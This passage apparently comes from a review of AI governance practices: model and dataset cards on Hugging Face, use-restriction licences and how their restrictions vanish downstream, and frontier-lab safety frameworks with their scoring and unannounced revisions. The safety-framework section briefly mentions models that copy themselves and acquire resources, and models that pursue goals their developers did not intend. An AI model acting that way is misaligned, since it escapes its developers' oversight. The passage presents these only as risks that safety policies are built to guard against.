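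Developers have an immediate reason to list a model's task and language, because people who filter their searches may otherwise miss it. The reward for describing the model's biases is much less certain. None of this is compulsory, and Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* tells students they can publish a model without a model card.

In 2022, Cohere, AI21 Labs and OpenAI published joint recommendations that advised developers to document their models' weaknesses. To follow that advice, a developer has to hear of it, agree with it, work out what it requires and set aside time for it before each release. By contrast, a form puts the request in front of developers when they are already uploading. Software that writes part of the model card goes further, because it fills in that part for everyone who uses it, including those who have never heard of model cards.

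*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024) provides direct evidence that a model-hosting site can shape what developers document. Of 32,111 model cards collected in October 2022, only 639 had a section on environmental impact. Automated model-building tools appear to have written 542 of these sections, since the text exactly matched the templates of AutoNLP and AutoTrain, the latter a Hugging Face product that trains models without requiring any code. Without those tools, 97 cards (0.3%) would have had the section. The exact match makes coincidence very unlikely, so this is an unusual case in which the spread of a practice can be traced to its cause.

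The same example shows how shallow such adoption can be. A developer whose software reported a carbon figure may never have looked at it.

### What developers write in the cards

About 43% of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 had a model card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Liang and colleagues then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models with cards |
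|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were far more likely to explain how they had trained a model than to describe its limitations. Training settings are already in a developer's code, but developers have to look for limitations before they can describe them. Hugging Face's user study found that sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. The share of model cards with a training section was also rising by about 0.2% a week, while the share with a section on limitations or evaluation was falling.

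Dataset cards, which document the data used to train and test models, had similar gaps. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card file, but 6,578 of the files were empty. Among the 7,433 cards with content, 86.0% of those for the 100 most-downloaded datasets had all five recommended sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

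Even the cards for popular datasets contained little about risk. Social impact, bias and other limitations together took up 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards. A third of all the cards had a section on how to use the dataset, although the template did not include one. Developers evidently do not need a prompt to add what their users will ask about.

In Laufer and colleagues' later, much larger snapshot, 67% of models had a card, so the practice had spread considerably while the site grew about 25-fold. The median card was 238 words long. Any README counts as a card, so the 67% includes some nearly useless ones, the shortest only 11 characters long.

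Laufer and colleagues also found that a parent model's card was, on average, about twice as long as the card of a model fine-tuned from it. About 30% of derivative models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". This wording was characteristic of fine-tuned models and adapters (small sets of extra parameters that modify a model), but not of merged or compressed models, so it probably comes from fine-tuning software.

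Almost every model in these family trees had a card, but this is partly an artefact of how parentage is recorded. Developers declare a model's parent in the card's metadata, so a derivative without a card may not show up as a derivative.

When a derivative model has a short card, readers can sometimes find the missing information in the parent model's card, but the parent's safety information may be wrong for the derivative. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as Williams and colleagues warned, and testing the parent cannot show whether that has happened. A derivative's card most needs a new description of the model's behaviour, which software cannot generate unless someone tests the model.

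### Whether the cards are accurate

Counting sections doesn't show whether their contents are true. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the 500 most-downloaded models that classify the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators compared each model's card with 39 elements of Hugging Face's template and found that 96% of the models had no information on bias, risks and limitations.

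Most of those 500 models have very few users, because the top 100 received over 99.99% of the downloads in this category. But if 96% of the 500 had no such information, only about 20 had any, so at least 80 of the top 100, the models that people do use, had none.

Kadasi and colleagues also tested the models and reported that about 88% of authors overstated their model's performance. This percentage can only describe authors whose cards gave a checkable result, not all 500, since about 80% of the models lacked detailed information on the model, its training and its evaluation. Some authors may have tested their models on easier data without meaning to mislead anyone. Still, a user who picks a model by its advertised score will probably be disappointed, and Liang and colleagues note that model cards have no equivalent of peer review to catch such errors.

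Sentiment classifiers are a narrow and fairly harmless group. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed a broader and more recent sample, the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety.

The safety information was often too vague to act on. Chae and colleagues criticise cards that warn a model "may generate harmful content" without reporting how anyone tested it or what went wrong. A company deciding whether to put such a model in a product for children would learn almost nothing from that warning.

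How much a card covered safety depended mainly on who wrote it. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety-related terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The earlier studies found that popular models and datasets had better cards, but they compared the most popular with the rest of the site, while Chae and colleagues looked only at the most popular. Models and datasets with many users seem more likely to have a card at all, but beyond that point a developer's own habits matter more, and Hugging Face's template has not made those habits uniform.

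### Whether better cards attract users

If fuller cards brought more downloads, developers would have a selfish reason to write them. Liang and colleagues tested whether they do by adding detailed cards to 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took around 40 minutes each. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

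They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group:

downloads = β₀ + β₁ × treated + β₂ × after + β₃ × (treated × after)

Here "treated" is 1 for models that received a new card and 0 for the others, and "after" is 1 for the weeks following the change. Because some models had far more downloads than others, the researchers divided each model's weekly downloads by its average before the change. β₂ measures the change in downloads in the comparison group, such as a seasonal dip, so β₃ is the extra change in the models with new cards.

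The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. A difference as large as the second batch's would be rare if the cards had no effect (p = 0.01).

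Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is weak, because they uploaded the batches only a week apart and the three weeks after each included the holiday. The comparison models were also measured over the holiday. With only 16 models in the second batch, one or two that happened to become popular could have raised the average considerably. The experiment justifies a larger one, but it doesn't establish that good documentation makes models more popular.

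Even a reliable increase in downloads would not show that anyone used the models more safely. The new cards might have attracted people who wanted installation instructions. *Learning From the Best*, a study of popular Hugging Face models, found sample code in 17 of the 18 cards it examined, but material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in only 12.

Hugging Face's defaults have been good at getting developers to publish something, and they work best for facts that the developer or software already has, such as the licence, base model and training settings. Writing about limitations takes time. At 40 minutes each, model cards for the roughly 610,000 models without one would take about 200 working years to write, and much of that effort would be wasted unless someone also tested the models. A search filter for models with published safety tests would give developers a stronger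 reason to run such tests, but the inflated scores on sentiment models suggest that someone would have to check the results.

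## Did licences that forbid harmful uses spread, and are they obeyed?

Each model page on Hugging Face has a field for the model's licence. An open-source licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 lets people copy, change and sell a model for any purpose, as long as they keep the licence text and the author's copyright notice. A use-restriction licence also permits reuse, but it forbids a list of harmful uses. The best-known family is RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses).

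Under OpenRAIL, the open version, anyone may use, modify and share the model except for the purposes on the forbidden list, and anyone who shares the model or a derivative of it must attach the same list (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*). Otherwise, someone could fine-tune the model slightly and release the result with no restrictions. Some developers add conditions unrelated to harm. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 2, one of its open-weight language models, requires a separate agreement with any company whose products have more than 700 million monthly users.

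### From BLOOM to Gemma

Researchers first proposed licences of this kind in 2018. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, argued that licences complement legislation by letting developers make their own view of responsible use legally enforceable. Developers also know things about their models that legislators do not. For example, a translation model that makes many mistakes may be fine for casual chat but dangerous for medical documents, and a general law could hardly set the limit for each model.

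In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, put the idea into practice with BLOOM, a multilingual language model. Its licence forbids using the model to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether someone will commit a crime. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released that August, had a similar licence. BigCode, a collaboration that trains models to write code, followed in 2023 with a licence that also bans generating malware.

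A ready-made licence was useful to small teams. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had released projects with use restrictions. One said licensing was outside the team's expertise and would have needed resources the team lacked. Another avoided modifying an existing open-source licence because users would struggle to tell the two versions apart.

There is good evidence that these early licences share a source. Stable Diffusion 2's licence repeats, word for word, BigScience's ban on using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Some of the same people were also involved. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, for example, co-wrote the RAIL group's guide to naming the licences and wrote Hugging Face's August 2022 article presenting OpenRAIL.

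Larger companies then released open-weight models with similar lists of forbidden uses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, name Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, DeepSeek's V2 and V3, and models from Tencent and Databricks. McDuff and colleagues compare the wording of the restrictions and give the harassment clauses as an example of their similarity. If Meta and Google took the practice from BigScience, then a research collaboration clearly influenced much larger firms.

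| Licence | Wording on harassment |
|---|---|
| BigScience | "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" |
| Llama 2 and 3 | "Engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" of people |
| Gemma | "Facilitating methods of harassment or bullying to intimidate, abuse, or insult others" |

These clauses show that all three groups wanted to ban harassment, but they are weak evidence that the groups borrowed wording from one another. Any lawyer drafting such a ban would probably use the word "harass" or "harassment", and the BigScience clause has almost nothing else in common with the other two. McDuff and colleagues also counted the two-word phrases that licences share and found that most licences overlapped by at least 10% with at least one other. Stock phrases alone could produce that much overlap between legal documents on the same subject.

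Gemma's clause more likely came from inside Google. Its opening phrase, about content that may harm "individuals or a group", also appears in Google's general policy for generative AI. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) dates that policy to March 2023, before Google released Gemma.

The evidence of copying between Google and Meta is much stronger. Both companies' policies prohibit the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession including, but not limited to", and then list the same examples in the same order. Two legal teams are unlikely to have written that sentence independently. Google's policy may have come first, since Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. But companies revise such policies, and both could have copied an older document.

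BigScience may still have made it seem normal to attach a list of forbidden uses to a model that anyone can download. But Meta and Google could also have adapted the usage policies that companies already had for AI services run on their own servers. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had recommended such policies in June 2022. The wording is therefore evidence that BigScience influenced Stable Diffusion's licence, but it remains a plausible guess that this influence extended to Llama and Gemma.

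### How far the licences spread

The licences spread quickly at first. In January 2024 McDuff and colleagues found 174,163 models on Hugging Face with a licence, and RAIL was the second most common type after Apache. The share with a RAIL licence had risen from close to zero to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. By 2025 the share was 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure from a separate count in April 2025.

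| Date | Models | Share of licensed models | Licences counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% | RAIL |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% | RAIL |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% | RAIL |
| April 2025 (Jewitt and colleagues) | 114,797 | 19.0% | Licences written for machine learning |
| 2025 (McDuff and colleagues) | about 79,000 | 12.1% | Licences with use restrictions |

The drop from 24.0% in 2024 to 12.1% in 2025 is a fair comparison, because the 2024 figure was a share of licensed models and the 2025 percentages must be too. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models in 2025, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. If the 61.5% with open-source licences were a share of all 1.7 million, it would amount to more than a million models, which is more than the total number with any licence.

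The categories match less well. The 2024 figure leaves out 3,566 models with the Llama 2 licence, and including them would raise the share to about 26%. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues counted every licence with use restrictions as a RAIL licence, so their category should have been wider than the 2024 one, yet their share was lower. Jewitt and colleagues grouped all licences written specifically for machine learning, which probably explains part of the difference between the two 2025 figures. Comparing their 19.0% with the 26% gives a much smaller drop.

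The share fell by either comparison, while the number of models rose from about 42,000 to at least 79,000. The share fell because most of the licensed models added in between had open-source licences, not because developers abandoned use restrictions en masse.

These figures also overstate how many developers chose to restrict harmful uses. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and follows its licence must pass on the restrictions, so one decision by its developers could produce thousands of restricted models. McDuff and colleagues found that image generators were the most common type of model with a use-restriction licence, and attribute this to Stable Diffusion. The RAIL licences were also less prominent among the most-used models, ranking fourth by downloads in January 2024, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

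An online tool that McDuff and colleagues launched in March 2024 provides better evidence of deliberate choice. It produces a licence with ten compulsory restrictions and lets the user add up to 15 more. Excluding obvious tests, people created 308 licences in 14 months, about half of them with added restrictions. This shows interest among developers, but the number is tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of licensed models on Hugging Face.

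### Where the restrictions disappear

A use-restriction licence requires people to keep its restrictions attached when they share the model and not to use the model for forbidden purposes. Researchers have measured how often the restrictions stay attached, but nobody has a comparable figure for forbidden uses, which mostly happen on computers that the model's developer cannot monitor.

Jewitt and colleagues compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of GitHub software that uses them. They collected data on 1.6 million models, selected 9,112 popular ones and searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned them. They then checked that the code loaded a model and did not merely name it in a comment, which left about 136,000 software projects.

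Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) had a project licence that conflicted with the model's. Most of these conflicts (84.9%) involved a model with a machine-learning licence in a project with a permissive licence, such as MIT. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licences led to a project that kept a licence of that kind.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. They counted a project as non-compliant if it left out the model's terms, even where the project's own code could legitimately have a different licence. When they used a compatibility table from the European Commission, which does not cover the use restrictions in machine-learning licences, the share fell to 3.2%.

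Another reason not to count all these projects as violations is that many programs contain only the model's name and download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs them. The programmer has arguably not shared the model, so the duty to pass on its restrictions may not apply. The study shows that the restrictions rarely appear in the software, but this does not prove that a third of these programmers broke a licence.

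Developers who release a modified model do share it, so the duty clearly applies to them. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 fine-tuned models with those of their parents and found that 15.0% differed. The changes were usually from restrictive licences to permissive ones or to copyleft ones, which require people to share derivatives on the same terms. The 15.0% figure probably understates how often restrictions disappear, because many parents had permissive licences with no restrictions to remove.

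Gemma's use restrictions can be lost when someone uploads a modified version under a different licence. Google's terms forbid sexually explicit uses such as sexual chatbots, and they require anyone who shares Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Gemma to write more natural dialogue, uploads the result to Hugging Face and selects Apache 2.0 as its licence. Laufer and colleagues found that Apache 2.0 and MIT, neither of which restricts use, were the most common replacements for the Gemma licence. A company looking for a model to run a companion app would then see only the Apache label, and could build a sexual chatbot without knowing that Google's terms forbid it.

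The restriction disappears when the hobbyist chooses the new licence, before the company writes any software. Checking the app would not recover it unless someone also traced the model back to Gemma.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure to be open outweighs developers' fear of legal action. Some developers probably want to escape the restrictions, but carelessness may explain much of the drift. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because it covers licences with almost no restrictions to escape.

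The researchers examined 4,077 models labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause licence. These licences all require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice. Only 4.2% of the models came with the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Large organisations did no better, with both present in only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the best-known publishers on Hugging Face. One widely used model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings, has an Apache label but no full licence text. The researchers linked it to 907 applications, whose developers did not receive the licence text with the model and so could not pass it on.

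Even when a model had both documents, applications that used it rarely kept its copyright notice. Of 2,104 links from such models to applications, only 121 (5.75%) led to an application that preserved the notice. Copying a notice is quick and free, so developers who left it out probably weren't trying to evade the terms.

The design of the hosting sites may matter more. Of the applications that Jewitt and colleagues examined on GitHub, where programmers usually include a licence file, 74.2% had both the licence text and the notice. On Hugging Face, the licence is mainly a label in the model card, which developers can fill in without opening the licence. The site's form makes it easy to record that a model has restrictions, but also to give a single word in place of the restrictions themselves. The audit covers only models whose training data and later use the researchers could trace, so the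 exact percentages may not hold for the rest of the site.

### Whether a court would enforce them

Better tools could help if developers are dropping licence restrictions by accident. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that choosing a different licence would resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts they found between models and applications. But even when developers keep a restriction, it will deter a determined abuser only if breaking it has consequences.

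Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that these licences are usually enforceable. Their main objection is that nobody may own the copyright in a model's weights. A software company can sue someone who breaks its licence because it holds the copyright in the code. But an automated process produces the weights, and United States copyright law generally requires a human author. A court might also deny the weights protection if it found them purely functional. A licence permits what would otherwise infringe the owner's rights, so if nobody owns the copyright, users may not need one.

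A developer could instead try to enforce the licence as a contract, but a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Someone who downloads a copy of Llama that another user has reposted may never have agreed to its terms. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright law leaves free. These are arguments about how judges, mostly in the United States, would probably rule, and a single test case could change them.

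As of the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its restrictions on harmful use, despite clear evidence of misuse. For example, people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its licence would almost certainly prohibit. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting unauthorised copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the requests. Companies that run models on their own servers can enforce their rules more easily, by closing accounts. OpenAI did this to a developer who had used its model to imitate the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

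Large companies can afford lawyers, so cost alone does not explain why they have not sued. But cost would probably stop the small teams that use RAIL licences from suing, and most of them could not discover a violation in the first place. McDuff and colleagues accept that tools for detecting violations are "severely lacking". They suggest hidden marks that would identify a model or its output, and a public forum for reporting misuse. A mark might show which model produced an image, but somebody would still have to find the image, identify its maker and take legal action.

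The open-source movement has a different objection, which would remain even if every restriction were enforceable. It holds that people must be free to run software for any purpose, study it, share it and share modified versions, and a ban on harmful uses contradicts the first of these freedoms. The principle also has practical reasons behind it. A hospital would have to decide whether its project counts as forbidden "medical advice", and a programmer who combines five models may have to satisfy five different lists of restrictions. McDuff and colleagues also worry about confusion, but they would keep the restrictions and standardise them.

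Vague or threatening terms can also discourage legitimate work. Midjourney once warned in its terms that it would find users whose copyright infringement cost it money and collect money from them. At the time, researchers were testing whether image generators reproduced copyrighted works. Midjourney removed the passage after researchers complained, a documented case of outsiders changing a company's terms.

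Use restrictions in a licence may deter some misuse even if nobody sues. A bank's legal department, for example, will probably avoid a model whose licence forbids the intended use, even if the bank could win in court. But this effect would be strongest among cautious companies, which are the least likely to make abusive images anyway. No study has yet compared misuse of similar models with and without restrictions.

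Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to prohibit. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to create sexual images of people without their consent. The case relied on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices, so the city did not have to prove that anyone had accepted a licence.

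Their argument also challenges a warning in the 2026 audit of permissive licences. Jewitt and colleagues warn that if a model lacks its licence text, ordinary copyright may apply, leaving only the author free to use it. If model weights have no copyright, that risk largely disappears, but MIT and Apache licences also lose much of their force for models. A ruling that freed users from RAIL's restrictions could therefore weaken the open-source licences too.

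### Developers that dropped the restrictions

Some developers have moved to licences without use restrictions. The clearest case among large developers is DeepSeek, which restricted the uses of V3 but released its later R1 model under the MIT licence. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, first released Dolma, a dataset for training language models, with use restrictions. It then replaced the licence with an open one, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on the data under Apache 2.0.

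There has also been some movement away from these licences. McDuff and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion changed from a RAIL licence to an open-source one and then back again. Several other model families, including Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi, already had versions under open-source licences without use restrictions. Microsoft puts some of the same advice in Phi's documentation, which asks users to obey the law and consider the risks of sensitive uses, but ignoring it does not breach the licence.

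These releases suggest that restricting harmful uses never became a settled norm for open-weight models. If it had, DeepSeek would have needed to justify dropping the restrictions. Developers who keep them may face more pressure to explain themselves. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI that requires the freedom to use a system for any purpose. A model under a RAIL licence therefore cannot be called open source by that standard.

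Some governments, however, support restrictions in licences. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers models that are highly open but whose licences do not allow unethical uses. California's AI Transparency Act goes further. It requires certain AI providers to make their systems add hidden information to the images and other content they generate, so that people can identify the content as AI-generated. If such a provider licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to preserve this ability. A provider that learns a licensee has removed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

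The California law's requirement resembles RAIL's duty to pass restrictions on, but it covers one technical feature instead of a long list of harmful uses. It also avoids part of the problem that Henderson and Lemley identify, because the statute requires the licensee to stop using the system once the provider has revoked the licence. The MIT licence contains no such condition, so a provider covered by the law would need to add a separate agreement to release a model under MIT.

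## Which safety practices did frontier labs take from outside?

BigScience may have inspired the use restrictions on Meta's and Google's models, but the wording of the licences is not enough to prove it. Dated documents make the origins of two other practices easier to trace. The first is the safety framework, a developer's written policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a small non-profit, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published one within about eight months. The second is provenance metadata, signed information attached to a file that records how the file was made and edited. Adobe, the company behind Photoshop, began promoting it in 2019.

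### METR's proposal

METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities and doesn't train frontier models. It was called ARC Evals until December 2023, when it left the research centre that housed it and became a separate non-profit. According to its *Featured Research* page, it had already evaluated GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with industry by March 2023.

It set out its idea on 26 September 2023, in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A responsible scaling policy specifies how capable a model its developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when the developer would have to stop until those protections improve. METR wanted each policy to cover five things:

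- limits, meaning the test results that would show it is unsafe to continue
- the protections needed to contain catastrophic risks
- evaluation procedures that would catch early warning signs
- the response if a model passes a limit, including a readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its word.

METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would need to stop users from getting that help, perhaps by training the model to refuse and monitoring how people use it. If the developer could not do this, it would have to keep everyone from using the model, including its own staff. It would also need security good enough to prevent theft of the model's weights. Without that security, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing models with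 the same ability until its security improved.

METR also foresaw that careful companies might slow down while careless ones kept going, so it suggested an exception. A developer could continue past its limits if it thought its rivals' models posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

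### Anthropic's policy and who inspired it

Anthropic published its policy a week before METR published the proposal. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American rules for handling dangerous organisms. Level 1 included programs that only play chess, and Level 2 included the Claude models of the time. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of autonomy. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the safeguards for it, the company would pause training or delay release. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

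Anthropic's own announcement credited ARC Evals (now METR) with "leadership in originating and spearheading" the broader framework, which it said had inspired its approach. It also singled out the non-profit's help with tests for autonomous capabilities. This contradicts what the dates alone would suggest, which is that METR copied Anthropic. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published by METR, also says that METR introduced the concept, but METR has an interest in being seen as the originator. Anthropic's acknowledgement is better evidence because it had little to gain from crediting another organisation.

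The best rival explanation is that Anthropic would have adopted its safety policy anyway. On 8 March 2023, six months before the policy came out, the company announced that it would soon make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards, which is the central idea of a safety framework. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible*, quotes the passage.

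This weakens METR's claim but does not refute it. METR dates its evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude to nine days after that announcement, so METR and Anthropic were probably already talking, and those talks may have influenced the plan. Anthropic would probably have published some kind of framework without METR, though perhaps later and with less on autonomous models. If so, METR influenced the policy's content and timing.

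Government pressure is another possible cause, since Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for what it called responsible capability scaling. But that support may have been one of the ways METR's idea spread. METR had been consulting several parties on the idea, and its footnote about them cites a speech by Britain's technology secretary, a press release from a California state senator and an Anthropic blog post.

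### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the AI summit in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares both frameworks with Anthropic's policy. All three set capability thresholds, required stronger safeguards as models approached them, and described conditions for halting deployment or development.

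Under its current framework, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capabilities, and while it is still developing a model with "Critical" capabilities. Google DeepMind sets capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

METR's influence on OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies is harder to establish than its influence on Anthropic's. Both companies could have followed Anthropic, as its chief executive was urging them to do. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* expressed hope for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries would build on one another's ideas. If OpenAI did follow Anthropic, METR influenced it only through Anthropic. METR has also advised developers on these policies directly, but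 similarities between the documents cannot show which route mattered more.

The wording of one company's policy does point to METR. METR used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with unfamiliar obstacles. Magic, a startup that makes coding models, lists a threat with the same name and abbreviation in its policy. Any company might worry about software that spreads by itself, but few would independently choose that name. Magic may have taken it from another company's policy, but the term still traces back to METR.

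### The smaller companies that signed at Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. Three frontier developers already had such frameworks, and governments got much smaller firms to commit to publishing them too. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published a framework for severe risks, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. The Forum requires its members to publish one, which explains some of the difference. The six non-members that did so were Cohere, the Emirati technology group G42, Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, Nvidia and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi,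 and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks.

Some of the published frameworks leave out much of METR's original idea. METR looked for nine elements in each document, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework has four of the nine and lacks both capability thresholds and halting conditions. It covers more everyday harms, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Cohere excluded the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, arguing that research on it was still immature.

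A safety framework without thresholds is defensible for a company whose models are well behind the best. METR said in 2023 that developers away from the frontier would need only much simpler policies, and it has since drafted an example for them. But a framework without thresholds doesn't specify when the company should stop.

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve documents against 65 criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. Each criterion receives one of seven values, from 0% if the framework does not mention it to 100% if the coverage is exemplary. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between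 them, and two others reviewed the results.

The researchers took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they expected low scores. Anthropic scored highest, with only 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best available provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The table shows the six companies outside the Forum, with the Forum members' average for comparison. The first column counts METR's nine elements, and the others give scores from Stelling and colleagues.

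| Company | Elements present | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 38% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% |
| Average of six Forum members | 8.8 | 24% | 26% |

The four smaller developers (G42, Magic, Naver and Cohere) averaged 13%. The Forum members did better, as they did in the White House study, but Anthropic and OpenAI account for much of their lead. The other four members averaged 19%.

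Small companies can do relatively well on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Naver scored higher than Google DeepMind (12%) or Meta (15%). A company can decide who may block a release without having a large testing team, and it can borrow methods that banks and airlines have used for decades.

G42's third place is weak evidence that a small developer can match frontier developers unaided. The researchers who assessed its framework worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that, as they disclose, had helped to write it. They also took their criteria from earlier work on risk management that probably informed SaferAI's advice to G42, so the high score is not surprising. The framework is still a second example of a non-profit helping to shape a developer's policy.

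Like the White House scores, these scores reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. For instance, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

### Changes that companies did not announce

A framework constrains its author less if the author can quietly rewrite it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of these documents and checked whether each company's own account of a revision mentioned what had changed. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, how firmly the company was bound or what would happen if a model crossed a limit. He then calculated two rates:

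strict rate = (unmentioned changes + partly mentioned changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = unmentioned changes ÷ all material changes

A change counted as partly mentioned if the company said which commitment or general type of commitment had changed, but not how. Across eight revisions for which companies published an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%.

In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The second version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and its list of twelve changes did not include this one. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it removed a figure from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, and the later one referred only to "historical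 rates".

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If we also count the 173 commitments that companies added, that share falls to just under half of all material changes. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, they failed to properly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

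These results are mostly about frontier developers, because Naver is the only one of the four smaller developers with more than one version to compare. Eleven of Naver's commitments became weaker, four became stronger and nine were new. But only an English summary of its first version is public, so some of the nine may be old commitments that the summary omitted.

Zhu relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models to classify the changes, including those in Anthropic's own policies, and no other person coded them independently. Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 changes, giving strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% in Zhu's final coding of the same sample. The classifications differed mainly on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. The exact rates are uncertain, but the general pattern held in both checks.

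### Anthropic's pause pledge

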